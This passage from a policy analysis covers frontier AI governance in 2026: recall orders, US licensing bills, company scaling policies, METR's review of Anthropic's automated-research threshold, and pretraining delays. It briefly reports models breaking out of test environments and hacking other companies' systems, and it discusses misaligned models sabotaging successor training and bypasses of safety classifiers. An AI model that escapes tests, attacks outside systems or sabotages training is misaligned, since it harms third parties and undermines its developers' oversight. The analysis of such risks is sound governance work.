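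The order lacked criteria, so Anthropic didn't know what it had to prove, which made the order harder to challenge and harder to end. Anthropic doesn't oppose recalls in principle. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that, days before the order, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment finds the risk unacceptable, with protection against political favouritism.

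Rasser proposes matching the response to the risk. A narrow bypass would require a repair and monitoring, a moderate risk would lead to narrower access, and only an acute threat would justify an emergency order. A new agency would check the claim within 72 hours and publish a written decision within 30 days, and a restriction would lapse if the agency missed its deadline. Under this proposal, Fable 5 would have stayed online if Anthropic's version of the facts is correct. If the government's version is correct, a temporary order could still have lasted longer than the real one did, so the 72-hour check would matter more than the 30-day deadline.

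Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have begun drafting a way to judge how serious a bypass is. They would score how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. A government could use such scores to choose between a repair and a recall, but it would need its own testers, since a developer whose model might be recalled has a reason to score the bypass low.

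## US licensing proposals: what exactly would need approval

A licence is permission to do something the law otherwise forbids. If the regulator does nothing, a product that needs a licence stays off the market, whereas one subject only to a recall power, such as the export controls that took Fable 5 offline, stays on it. American licensing proposals have differed on what would need permission.

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate committee for an agency that would license AI models above a certain level of ability. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors, some of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, made a fuller case. It argued that dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a released model, and that copies can spread quickly. It proposed safety standards, a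 duty to register and report, and a way to enforce both. An authority could punish violations or, more strictly, developers could need a licence to release a frontier model and perhaps to train one.

Their version allowed granular control. A risk assessment would determine how a developer could release a model, from no restrictions to no release, with safeguards in between. Later proposals keep the testing but differ in whether they give the regulator these intermediate options.

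### Four things that can trigger a licence

Training compute is the easiest trigger to apply because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to require government testing for developers whose systems cross a compute threshold. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, set its threshold at 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later substantial modification, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A developer therefore couldn't stay below the threshold by training a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then substantially modifying it with another 3 × 10^25, since the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

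A compute trigger also covers huge models with no dangerous skill, and it misses small programs such as MegaSyn, which produced its list of toxins on a laptop. The threshold also goes out of date. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations today will take about 3 × 10^25 in two years. The regulator can lower the threshold, but then a larger number of harmless models will need permission.

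A trigger based on measured capability follows the danger more closely. A model's ability to write working exploits, for example, would determine whether it needs a licence, regardless of its size. But nobody can measure an ability before the model has it, so this trigger comes too late to stop the training. It also rewards careless testing, since a model may fail a hacking test only because the testers gave it poor tools. A practical law would probably use compute or company size to decide which models need testing, and test results to decide which need a licence.

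A law can instead require a licence for particular uses, such as diagnosing patients, whichever model is used. The European Union's AI Act bases many of its duties on how a system is used. This approach covers a weak model used for a dangerous task without restricting the model's other uses. But it depends on users applying for a licence, and a gang that writes ransomware won't apply.

A licensing requirement can also apply to companies based on their revenue or research spending. All of a covered company's models then come under supervision, including those it uses only internally. This approach doesn't cover a small developer with one very dangerous model, or anyone who downloads and alters an open-weight model.

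### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It asks developers to give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release, but disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, called the order an important step but argued that Congress still had to write a national law.

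Ten days later the government forced Anthropic's models offline, and within the month it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved customers. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one.

The White House denies that companies need its permission, and on paper a developer that hears nothing may release its model. But the developer can't be sure that the Commerce Department won't order the model off the market the next day. This gives it good reason to wait for explicit approval, so the effect is close to that of a licence.

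The administration reportedly finished the framework for these reviews in early August but declined to publish it. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests American models.

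The Center for American Progress describes the covered models as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. This threshold rises as the best models improve, so a model with the hacking skill of Mythos Preview would have been covered in spring 2026 but could be exempt a few years later. Exempting it would make sense if attackers could get the same skill elsewhere by then, but would otherwise be dangerous.

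An agency normally makes a rule by publishing a draft, taking comments and giving its reasons, and a court can strike the rule down. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and is an attempt to avoid this process. A formal licensing law could give a developer published criteria, a deadline and a right to appeal. The June system put pressure on developers without these protections, so some objections to it are reasons to pass a licensing law.

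Secrecy also makes favouritism easier. The Center for American Progress imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to new models before an election, while refusing the Democratic National Committee. It accepts that a president may need power to restrict a model temporarily, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it wants mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

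### Three bills in Congress

The White House has since gone further without a new law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It also compares the three main proposals before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

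Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Its duties grew with the developer's size and included audits, incident reports and published risk-management plans, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The largest developers would also have faced continuing assessment by licensed private bodies called independent verification organisations. According to BillTrack50's summary, these bodies would have judged whether a developer's plans did enough to reduce catastrophic risk, so they would have been assessing the company's precautions as much as any one model.

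The July bill defined catastrophic risk as harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of property damage, according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*. It would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model, or only limit it, if such a risk was imminent. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. The July version would have overridden some state laws on transparency and auditing, while the revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three.

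The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, is the only one of the three proposals that Hashim and colleagues describe as a full licensing regime. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would do the testing. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and said legislation should require them everywhere (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

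The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would test models before internal use and before release, and models would have to meet government standards. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
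|---|---|---|---|
| Main object of review | Developers' safety plans and advanced models | Advanced models before release | Advanced models before internal use or release |
| Who tests | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators |
| Who can block a model | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary |
| Approval needed for every covered release | No | Yes | Tests and standards, with a power to block |
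| Partial conditions | The July version let the Secretary limit a model in an emergency | Hashim and colleagues mention none | Limits on capability growth, required human oversight |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in allowing partial restrictions during development. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, could make a company "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. It could also require a stated level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI without people. Under such a ban, a company could still use AI to write and test code as long as its researchers remained in charge.

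MONITOR does not specify whether the regulator could approve a model on condition that the developer blocks one ability or vets some users. The licence would be a granular control if so. Otherwise the regulator could only approve or refuse, which would make the licence binary however carefully the verifiers test the model.

A licence that a developer needs only for release comes too late to prevent accidents during testing. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from the office of Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, cites models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. But most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, although the Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once. By comparison, an open-weight model took only about seven months to match Mythos-class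 hacking in 2026.

### One model under two kinds of licence

A new model might be far better at hacking than any model on sale, but only slightly better at everything else. Under a whole-model licence, the regulator would have to approve or refuse the entire model. The developer would need permission only for the hacking skill if licences were capability-specific, so it could sell the rest immediately behind a safety classifier and offer the full version to security workers it has vetted.

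| User | Whole-model licence refused | Whole-model licence granted | Capability-specific licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelist | Keeps an older model | Gets the new model | Gets the new model |
| Programmer fixing bugs | Keeps an older model | Gets the new model | Gets it, with some harmless requests blocked |
| Bank's security team | Keeps an older model | Gets the full hacking skill | Gets the full hacking skill after vetting |
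| Security hobbyist who can't pass vetting | Keeps an older model | Gets the full hacking skill | Gets the new model without most of the hacking skill |
| Criminal | Keeps an older model | Gets the full hacking skill | Has to get past the classifier or the vetting |

Suppose ten million ordinary customers would each gain $2 a month over the models they already use, and 50,000 security workers would each gain $400. Unrestricted release would then bring $40 million in benefits a month, split equally between the two groups. Under the capability-specific licence, false positives reduce the ordinary customers' gain by 5%, and 30,000 of the security workers pass vetting. The monthly benefit falls to $31 million, but the licence prevents 90% of the harm.

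| Monthly harm with no restrictions | Net benefit if granted | Net benefit if refused | Net benefit, capability-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $35 million | 0 | $30.5 million |
| $30 million | $10 million | 0 | $28 million |
| $100 million | −$60 million | 0 | $21 million |
| $400 million | −$360 million | 0 | −$9 million |

The capability-specific licence is best if the harm is between $10 million and $310 million a month. Below that range, the licence costs more than the harm it prevents, and above it, even a tenth of the harm is too much. The regulator needs only a rough estimate to know that the harm is in this range, but it must be able to impose conditions.

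The capability-specific licence is the better choice over a narrower range of harms if the model is no better than its rivals at ordinary work and costs the same. Ordinary customers then lose nothing when the regulator refuses the licence, so the capability-specific licence saves only the $12 million that vetted security workers would lose. Refusal becomes the better choice once the harm exceeds $120 million. A whole-model ban therefore costs least when the model is exceptional only at something dangerous, and most when it is also a large advance in medicine or programming.

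A regulator that can only approve or refuse may still end up with granular control if the developer can apply again. It could refuse the bare model and later approve the same model with a classifier and vetted access. The developer would design the safeguards, and the regulator would decide whether they were good enough. This works only if the law licenses the product people use rather than the trained parameters, because safeguards around the parameters would make no difference to an application to license them. This approach also does little for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can leave out the classifier.

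### Measuring and separating an ability

Licensing assumes that someone can measure danger reliably. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, warns that the proposal's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risk and third-party audits, depend on methods that don't exist yet. It argues that the duties the proposal lists are steps in a sequence, and that the proposal leaves out earlier steps.

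Even a good test can put similar models on opposite sides of a legal threshold. Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated network attack in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two, so a law requiring a licence for models with a success rate above 25% would have covered only Mythos Preview. A model whose true success rate is 30% has a 38% chance of scoring below 25% in ten attempts, and about an 11% chance in 100 attempts.

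Repeating a test reduces random error, but it doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. This problem is worse for the SAFE AI Act's limit on capability growth, because the regulator would have to compare models released months apart on a common scale. Limits on inputs such as computing power would be easier to check but less closely tied to danger.

Developers deciding whether to release a model rely on much the same tests as a regulator would, so poor measurement is not always a reason to leave models unregulated. But it does make some forms of licence better than others. A regulator can ask for evidence it knows how to judge, such as whether skilled testers got past the safeguards within a fixed time. It can also approve a limited release and decide on the rest after seeing the results.

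The capability-specific licence is affected most when one ability is hard to separate from a model's others. The regulator can restrict who has access instead, but this shuts out honest users who fail the vetting. Where neither restriction works, the whole-model licence has an advantage because it doesn't require separating abilities or users.

### Incumbents and free speech

Licences can protect established companies from competition. If an application costs $10 million, a developer with $10 billion of yearly revenue spends 0.1% of it, while one with $50 million spends 20%. A delay in approval also does more damage to a start-up with only one product. Critics have been suspicious of licensing since 2023, partly because Altman, whose company led the market, was among those who asked for it.

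In 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it harder than before to stop a dangerous release. If Anthropic was protecting its business, as he suspects, it saw more advantage in weak rules than in strict ones that would burden its rivals. A licence could still shut out competitors, whether or not the leading companies asked for it.

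Duties that grow with a developer's size, as in the FRONTIER Act, reduce this burden, but they are lightest for the smallest developers, which may have the fewest people working on safety. An American licence also cannot stop criminals from downloading a foreign open-weight model. If such a model has the same dangerous capability as the licensed one, the licence mainly burdens people who obey it.

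The First Amendment's protection of free speech may also limit licensing. American courts distrust rules that make people get permission before publishing. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide promptly and courts to review their decisions quickly. In 1999, a federal appeals panel treated encryption source code as protected speech, but the court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. Courts haven't settled how far this protection extends to a model's parameters or answers. A licence based on a model's hacking ability would be easier to defend than one based on its political answers. The Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly demand changes to such answers as a condition of release.

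### Regulating the use or the company instead

Opponents of licensing argue that the law should punish harmful uses, because the danger lies in what people do with a model. But when a model breaks out of a test and attacks another company, as in the incidents that Jacobs cites, no user has chosen a harmful use. A court could make the developer pay, as the SAFE AI Act intends, but only after the damage is done.

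In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and other groups asked for mandatory government safety standards and independent evaluation of models and their development. The groups complained that neither the public nor lawmakers could tell whether companies were keeping their own safety commitments. This suggests a need to supervise the company, because testing a finished model shows little about how its developer protects the trained parameters or uses the model in its own research.

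Ball and Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 for regulating large developers rather than individual models. The 2026 bills move partly in that direction. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would assess companies' safety plans, and the SAFE AI Act's evaluators would work inside the companies. A supervisor that already knows a developer's systems can review a new model faster than one that starts from scratch with each application, and it doesn't need a perfect definition of which models are dangerous.

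Company-based regulation can still become all-or-nothing. If the regulator can punish a serious failure only by suspending the company's licence, it has to withdraw every model at once, including old ones that nobody considers dangerous. It will rarely do so, and the company will know that. The regulator therefore needs smaller penalties, such as fines or a limit on one model. The SAFE AI Act provides for civil penalties as well as emergency orders, which would let the government punish a company for breaking a safety rule without cutting off its customers.

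## Responsible scaling policies: safeguards tied to capability thresholds

Licensing bills would let a regulator hold back a dangerous model, but the leading developers already have written rules for holding back their own. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed within a year. The companies wrote these policies voluntarily, but lawmakers have since built on them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research institute GovAI, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as examples.

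### From a dangerous ability to a required safeguard

Under a responsible scaling policy, a company sets a threshold for a dangerous capability and tests new models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must have the safeguards the policy requires in place before it develops the model further or deploys it.

A model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. In May 2025 the company couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a threshold of this kind. It released the model with classifiers that block help with such weapons, exemptions for trusted users, and better protection of the trained parameters against theft.

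These safeguards are granular enough that someone asking Opus 4 about tax law would never notice them. The rule becomes all-or-nothing when the safeguards aren't ready. Anthropic's original policy, as GovAI describes it, would then have required the company to pause development and deployment, so even users with tax questions would have had to wait for the weapons filter.

A rule like this can be useful even if the company never has to pause. Suppose a delay costs a developer $50 million a week, and finishing a filter early costs $20 million. If the unfinished filter would hold up a release by four weeks, the developer saves $180 million by finishing it early. Without the pause rule, it would save $20 million by not finishing early. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls this effect a "forcing function" and counts it among the policy's past successes.

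Testing is the weakest step. A test has to give a warning before an ability becomes dangerous, because the model keeps improving between tests. Anthropic's first policy therefore required a sixfold safety buffer, measured in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish that buffer (Anthropic, 2026). It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

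Since October 2024, Anthropic's staff have had to argue that a model is far enough from a threshold, regardless of how it scores on any fixed test. This puts the burden of proof on the company, but outsiders mostly can't check the company's judgement the way they could check the pass mark it replaced. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models could automate AI research, and it said its assessments had become more subjective than it would like.

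### How three companies' policies differ

The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework. A misaligned AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks with thresholds | Biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
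| Effect of a threshold | Planned safeguards and a published risk assessment | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", during development too | A reviewed argument that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| Internal use | Published analysis of the riskiest internal models | Safeguards at "Critical", and against misalignment in large-scale use | Review before large-scale use of models that could speed up AI research |
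| If rivals lack safeguards | No promise to pause alone | May adjust its requirements | Treats some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry |

None of Anthropic's thresholds covers hacking, so the company's most drastic restriction of early 2026, withholding Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability, went beyond what its thresholds required. A company that considers only the risks on its list may miss new ones.

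In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for a halt to development at that level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. By December, OpenAI had released Astra models to the public, so the threshold worked as a condition that the company judged it could meet rather than as a ban.

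Internal use matters because a model can cause harm before any customer gets it. Thieves can steal its parameters, a misaligned model can sabotage the training of its successor, and a very capable one can speed up AI research beyond the company's ability to check the results. Classifiers on a public product don't address these risks. Anthropic's policy addresses them mainly by requiring disclosure. When the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than earlier models, it has 30 days to publish an analysis and can use the model in the meantime.

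### February 2026: no more promises to pause alone

On 24 February Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its commitment to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

For models that could automate research, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all important AI development and use AI to search them for problems, among other measures. It recommends that the industry go much further, with security that can stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model and a strong argument that the model has no dangerous goals. Anthropic says it cannot commit to that standard alone.

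The company's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses and the others don't, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. If a pause would displace 80% of the harm from a model's misuse to a rival's model, it would give up all of the model's benefit to prevent the other 20%.

This argument is stronger for misuse than for accidents. A criminal whom Anthropic turns away can go to another company, but if Anthropic's own model would have sabotaged its successor, a pause prevents that sabotage completely. The pause could still backfire if it put a more careless company in the lead.

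Anthropic kept two commitments to delay. One applies if it has, or will soon have, a model above the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other applies if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Neither applies if a competitor with weak safety measures has a comparable model, which is when a delay is most expensive. An April revision clarified that the company could still choose to pause in any situation.

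Anthropic now uses public goals as its forcing function, grading itself on them but not treating them as binding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one of these goals on 6 October. The goal was to build, by January 2027, an internal method of getting past its weapons classifiers that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of all the outsiders in its reward programme. When the work is going well, a public goal can motivate staff about as well as a pause rule. If Anthropic misses a goal, it must report the failure, but it can go on training and releasing models.

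### METR and the threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, automation is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling here means two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Making every researcher twice as productive might not double the rate of progress, since research also depends on other things, such as computing power for experiments.

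On 8 July Anthropic narrowed the threshold's definition so that steady or slowing progress does not meet it, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic argued that such a trend might well continue at the same pace, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway acceleration. It admitted that the threshold had proved hard to define.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, included a section on automated research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then reviewed that section with access to non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

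A warning threshold should trigger before the risk is high, so both of METR's findings can be true. Its companion assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important point.

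According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic stated on 10 November, five days after the review, that it had met the threshold. The statement appeared in a filing for its stock-market listing. Anthropic based this finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. An earlier version of the filing had already warned that Anthropic might soon meet the threshold, so METR's review may not have caused the change. If the July models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic recognised this almost four months late.

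The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that the two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. But some of the policy's strictest duties, including outside review of heavily redacted risk reports, apply to models that cross the threshold. The finding did not require Anthropic to stop anything, and if no current model has crossed the threshold, it may not have changed the rules for any product on sale.

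### The delay of the next model

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), it also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on stronger models to projects such as alignment, and kept selling its existing models. Amodei said he might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

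Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Pausing release protects the public from misuse of a model that already exists, but a thief could still steal that model from Anthropic's servers. Delaying the training run also prevents theft until then, because the model doesn't exist before it is trained.

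Nothing in the scaling policy seems to have required either step. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the training delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With competitors that close, Anthropic probably didn't have the clear lead that would have obliged it to delay. The company acted at its own discretion, nine months after arguing that it couldn't promise to pause alone. Its voluntary restraint had some value, but customers and governments can't rely on it next time.

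The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used a model to estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the 42 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate is small because it assumes other research continues. Anthropic's staff can still test new methods in smaller experiments, with help from the models they already have, and the January run can use whatever they discover. Research slows mainly because the next, more helpful model arrives later.

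The forecast covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive. It leaves out any improvement in safety during the six weeks, which was the stated purpose of the delay. If better security cuts the chance that someone steals the new model from 4% to 3%, and a theft would do $10 billion of damage, the delay prevents $100 million of expected harm even if the capabilities arrive on the same day. The assumption that research continues as before also does not account for the 100 employees who changed jobs or any effect on other companies.

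The same catching up also reduces the delay's downsides. If the January model is better than the November one would have been, customers lose less than six weeks of progress, and Anthropic loses less than six weeks in its race with OpenAI. Lifland's estimate is therefore a poor measure of whether the delay was worthwhile, though it does give good reason to doubt that the delay slowed AI much.

### A waiting period for one internal use

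Anthropic also adopted, as an experiment, a narrower rule for its own staff. For 14 days after the company trains a model that advances the frontier, staff may not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable, though they may use it for other work, such as safety research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days for all frontier developers.

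The table gives median delays from Lifland and from Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Both analyses used the same group's forecasting model, so their results are not independent.

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
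| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

In these forecasts, a 14-day limit on one use postpones danger longer than a six-week delay in training a whole model does. The limit applies again to every new model, and it directly slows the process by which AI speeds up AI research. The figures depend on companies keeping to the limit throughout the period of rapid progress, which an experiment by one company doesn't guarantee.

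The waits also add up to less than one might expect. The mathematician Olle Häggström supposes that Claude will go through six more generations between the start of rapid self-improvement and a dangerous level of ability. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, but Gould and Bostock's estimate is less than half of that, because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop. Lifland considers it useful practice for a longer wait. In September, Amodei hoped that pacing might add a year or two, but by these forecasts even his 60-day proposal would fall well short of that.

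### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A company or a government could set a risk threshold, a limit on the expected harm it will tolerate, instead of setting thresholds for what a model can do.

Suppose that, without AI, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a biological attack that kills 100,000 people, or 10 expected deaths a year. If a model without safeguards raises the chance to 3 in 10,000, it adds 20 expected deaths a year. If the limit is 5 additional expected deaths a year, the safeguards have to remove at least three-quarters of the added risk. A capability threshold would show that the model needs safeguards, but not how much of the risk they have to remove.

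Nobody can measure these probabilities well. If the chance without safeguards is really 12 in 10,000, the model adds 110 expected deaths, and the safeguards have to prevent more than 95% of them. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a sensible compromise in which companies would use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds for their decisions.

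The companies' policies mostly express tolerable risk in words. Anthropic recommends that developers show that users won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI aims to "sufficiently minimize" severe risks, and its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what counts as sufficient. A critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised the new attention to misaligned models in internal use but objected that the sections on safeguards don't state how certain OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

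A risk threshold also has to specify whether it limits total risk or only the risk a company adds. If a rival has already published an equally capable model without safeguards, expected deaths are already at 30 a year, and a second such model adds almost none. A limit on added risk would let the second company release its model without safeguards too, while a limit on total risk would forbid the release even though that would save hardly anyone. Anthropic's policy allows the company to argue from added risk, but it must then admit that the total is high. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve.

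### Companies as judges of their own limits

A company that writes its own thresholds can move them when they become inconvenient. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as employees working for a foreign government. Eight days later it applied the standard for the first time, to Opus 4. Its reasoning was defensible, since it expected the danger to come from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards and thought that theft by the few employees capable of it would add little. But the timing makes it hard to tell whether this argument or the approaching deadline prompted the change. The July 2026 change to the research threshold raises the same question, because it took effect a week before Anthropic assessed its models for the August report.

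OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category in its Preparedness Framework in 2025 because it judged that the risk did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and noted that the earlier framework had a "Critical" level for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their beliefs.

The companies reply that the science is young and that fixed rules go out of date. Anthropic dropped its detailed lists of future safeguards because it found them too rigid, and it publishes each revision with its reasons. At least 200 employees must see the full risk reports, staff can report violations anonymously, and an outside party checks about once a year whether the company followed its procedures. Outside review can produce substantive criticism, as METR's did, but a reviewer can only publish its disagreement.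 The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide what happens to the model, although a regulator could overrule them under the licensing bills in Congress.

Competition also weakens the policies. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every company has a clause like this, one careless release can give each of them a reason to relax its requirements. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

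Amodei thinks competition can also raise standards. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He is describing his own company, but the effect is plausible for practices that are cheap to copy. It is less plausible for a long pause, since a rival that also paused would give up revenue and might gain only a few recruits.

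Another objection would apply even if the companies were honest and had no rivals. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticises rules that let a company continue as long as it can argue convincingly that its model is safe. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. He also doubts that anyone yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Under commercial pressure, auditors may approve weak arguments, and the company then continues with their endorsement.

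Lifland would instead cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors could measure computing power much more easily than they could judge a safety argument, and the cap would slow progress before anyone had built a dangerous model. But it would also slow research that makes models cheaper or more reliable, which a threshold for one dangerous ability does not restrict.

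## The EU AI Act: rules that depend on what AI is used for

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, bases its rules mostly on what people use AI for, while company scaling policies start from what a model can do. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants has the same duties under the Act whether the software runs on a frontier model or a much simpler program. A company that uses the same frontier model to suggest films has very few duties. Lawmakers only have to rank uses by how dangerous they are, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's rule for holding back the riskiest sectors.

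### Bans, high-risk uses, labels and models

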